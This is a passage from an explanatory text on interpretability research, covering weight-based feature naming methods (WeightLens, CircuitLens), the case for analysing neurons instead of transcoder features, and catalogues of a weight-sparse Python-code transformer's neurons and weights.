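The weights between features could in principle provide an account that holds for every prompt, but interference between features makes them hard to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest led to features with no obvious relation to games. They got a clearer list by also taking into account how often two features are active together. This correction works poorly for inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active at the same time as it.

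Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use the weights to write the names themselves. Their first method, WeightLens, exploits the limited vocabulary that makes gradient ascent on text so awkward. A program can score every token directly, by multiplying its embedding by the weights through which a feature reads its input:

1. Score all tokens and keep only extreme outliers.
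2. Find earlier features with unusually strong weights to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run each candidate token through the model, and discard it if the feature stays inactive.
4. Merge different forms of the same word.

The method needs no collection of texts, so it avoids the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, and it needs no second language model to write the description. But its names are more limited, because a list of tokens cannot describe a feature that depends on context. WeightLens found descriptions that passed the third step for 59% of the features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma-2 and 25% in a small Llama model.

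A language model scored the descriptions of about 250 features per layer. It wrote new texts from the descriptions, and those based on WeightLens descriptions were generally better at activating the feature than those based on descriptions from top examples. Methods that use top examples did better on a measure of whether the feature responds only to what its description mentions. This fits the idea that many features respond to a word and also to contexts that cannot be identified from the weights. When WeightLens found no description, the descriptions from top examples were usually poor too.

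The second method, CircuitLens, is for features that depend on context. It takes texts that activate a feature, identifies which earlier tokens contributed through attention, and hides the rest. It then groups the texts by the features and attention components that caused the activation, so texts on different topics can share a group. A language model describes each group and combines the descriptions.

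One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2 seemed to respond to assorted nouns. Hiding the irrelevant words in the texts revealed that it responds to things already mentioned, or marked by words such as "this" or "former". A feature in layer 21 activated on the word "on" and certain verbs, but mainly made the model continue with phrases like "the basis of". A name based only on what activates it would have missed this role, just as the name "full stops" might miss the role of the neuron in OpenAI's example.

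The quality of CircuitLens's descriptions still depends on the texts it uses, and the largest collection gave the best results. But with 24 million tokens, it was competitive with older methods that used 2.3 billion. All methods scored low on whether changing a feature moves the model's output in the direction its description implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since other features can have the same effect, and suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits instead. Until someone runs those tests, the scores are stronger evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a feature than that they capture its effect on the output.

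### The case for returning to neurons

Transcoders share the drawbacks of other learned dictionaries, and someone has to train them. Neurons avoid these problems because they are already part of the model.

Studies of arithmetic suggest that neurons are sometimes good enough units for circuit analysis. Nikankin and colleagues analysed neurons directly and concluded that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that jointly favour the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic later studied addition using features and found broadly the same rules.

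In their wider comparison, the researchers built graphs from the neurons of the 18-layer model, setting all activations below a threshold to zero because strong activations are easier to interpret. At a given level of interpretability, the neurons reproduced the model much less well than features from either cross-layer transcoders or simpler transcoders that cover one layer at a time. This may be partly because the threshold discards weak activations, which can also affect later layers, as those of the curve detector 3b:379 do. Still, the researchers say that graphs of neurons can produce useful insights, and a researcher who cannot train a transcoder could start with them.

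A more radical approach is to train a model whose neurons are easier to name. In a weight-sparse model, most weights are exactly zero. If a neuron could read from 2,000 places but has only five non-zero weights, a person can look at all five without ranking them or estimating the combined effect of many small ones. A zero weight also can't add a meaningless connection like those that clutter the list for the game feature.

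OpenAI has trained a weight-sparse transformer on Python code, and Neuronpedia now has a public catalogue of the model's neurons. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, explain that a reader can select a neuron to see which channels it reads from and writes to, each with a machine-written label. They warn that the work is not fully validated and advise caution before using it for research.

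Standard programs for naming neurons returned phrases like "snippets of code", which fit everything the model processes, so the team wrote one specifically for Python. They also had to simplify their collection of code, because its comments and variable names contained words the model had never encountered, and the examples that activated each neuron most strongly made no sense. Positive and negative activations both carry meaning in this model, so each neuron needs two names. One neuron activates positively on the keyword "for" and negatively on the function "sorted".

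Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim's Weightpedia is a catalogue of individual weights in the same model. They pick a non-zero weight at random, set it to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples of code. They then compare samples on which the weight matters a great deal with samples on which it hardly matters, and try to write a short Python function or search pattern that predicts when it will matter. This is a stricter standard than a label that sounds right, because anyone can run the function on new code and count its errors. Choosing weights at random also avoids the bias of publishing only the ones that are easy to explain.

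Such a catalogue applies only to its own model, so names for the neurons of a small model trained only on Python do not carry over to those of Claude or Gemma. A researcher can train a transcoder for a language model already in use, but has to train a new model from scratch to get sparse weights.
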